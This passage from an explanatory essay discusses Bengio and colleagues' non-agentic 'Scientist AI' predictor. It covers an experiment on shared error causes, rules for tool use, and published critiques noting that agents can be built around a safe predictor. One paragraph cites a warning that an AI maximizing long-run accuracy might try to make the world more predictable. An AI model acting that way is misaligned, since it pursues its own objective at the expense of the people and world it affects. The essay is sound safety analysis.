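An easier experiment would test whether errors have shared causes. Researchers could train 10,000 small predictors to about the same loss and choose two safety questions, each of which 1% of them get wrong. If the errors are independent, about one predictor should get both wrong. If half of the predictors that miss one question also miss the other, about 50 will. Repeating this with many questions would show how quickly the probability of a run of errors falls as the run gets longer. The experiment could refute the independence heuristic without anyone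 finding a dangerous agent, though small networks might have fewer shared causes of error than large ones.

### The system around the predictor

Even a safe predictor can become part of an unsafe system. Appendix C.1 considers the objection that a competitive AI has to act, for instance by running experiments, searching databases and calling other software. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate, audited code or people can take these actions while the predictor only answers questions. The predictor may use a tool's results as evidence, but training must not reward it for the effects of its tool calls on the world. If a learned component chooses the tools, a call should count as successful when it improves the predictions.

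This last rule needs care because a component that chooses actions to improve predictions has its own objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an AI that maximized its long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. The 2026 paper limits this danger by keeping the dataset fixed and judging tools by the current question. It also says that the theorem would not cover a predictor trained on feedback from its own actions.

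Published criticism has focused on this wider system. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal doesn't fully work out what would happen if it succeeded, and that it would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The essay also gives practical and theoretical reasons to doubt that the method would work. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* discusses an earlier bound on harm that Bengio and others published in 2025. It considers the bound a rigorous first step, but points out that no theorem about a training objective can stop someone from building an agent around the trained predictor.

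Neither critique addresses C_bad or R_shell. The second critique's point about agents also applies to the new theorem. Bengio and colleagues accept this point and leave the safety of agents built on their predictor to future work.
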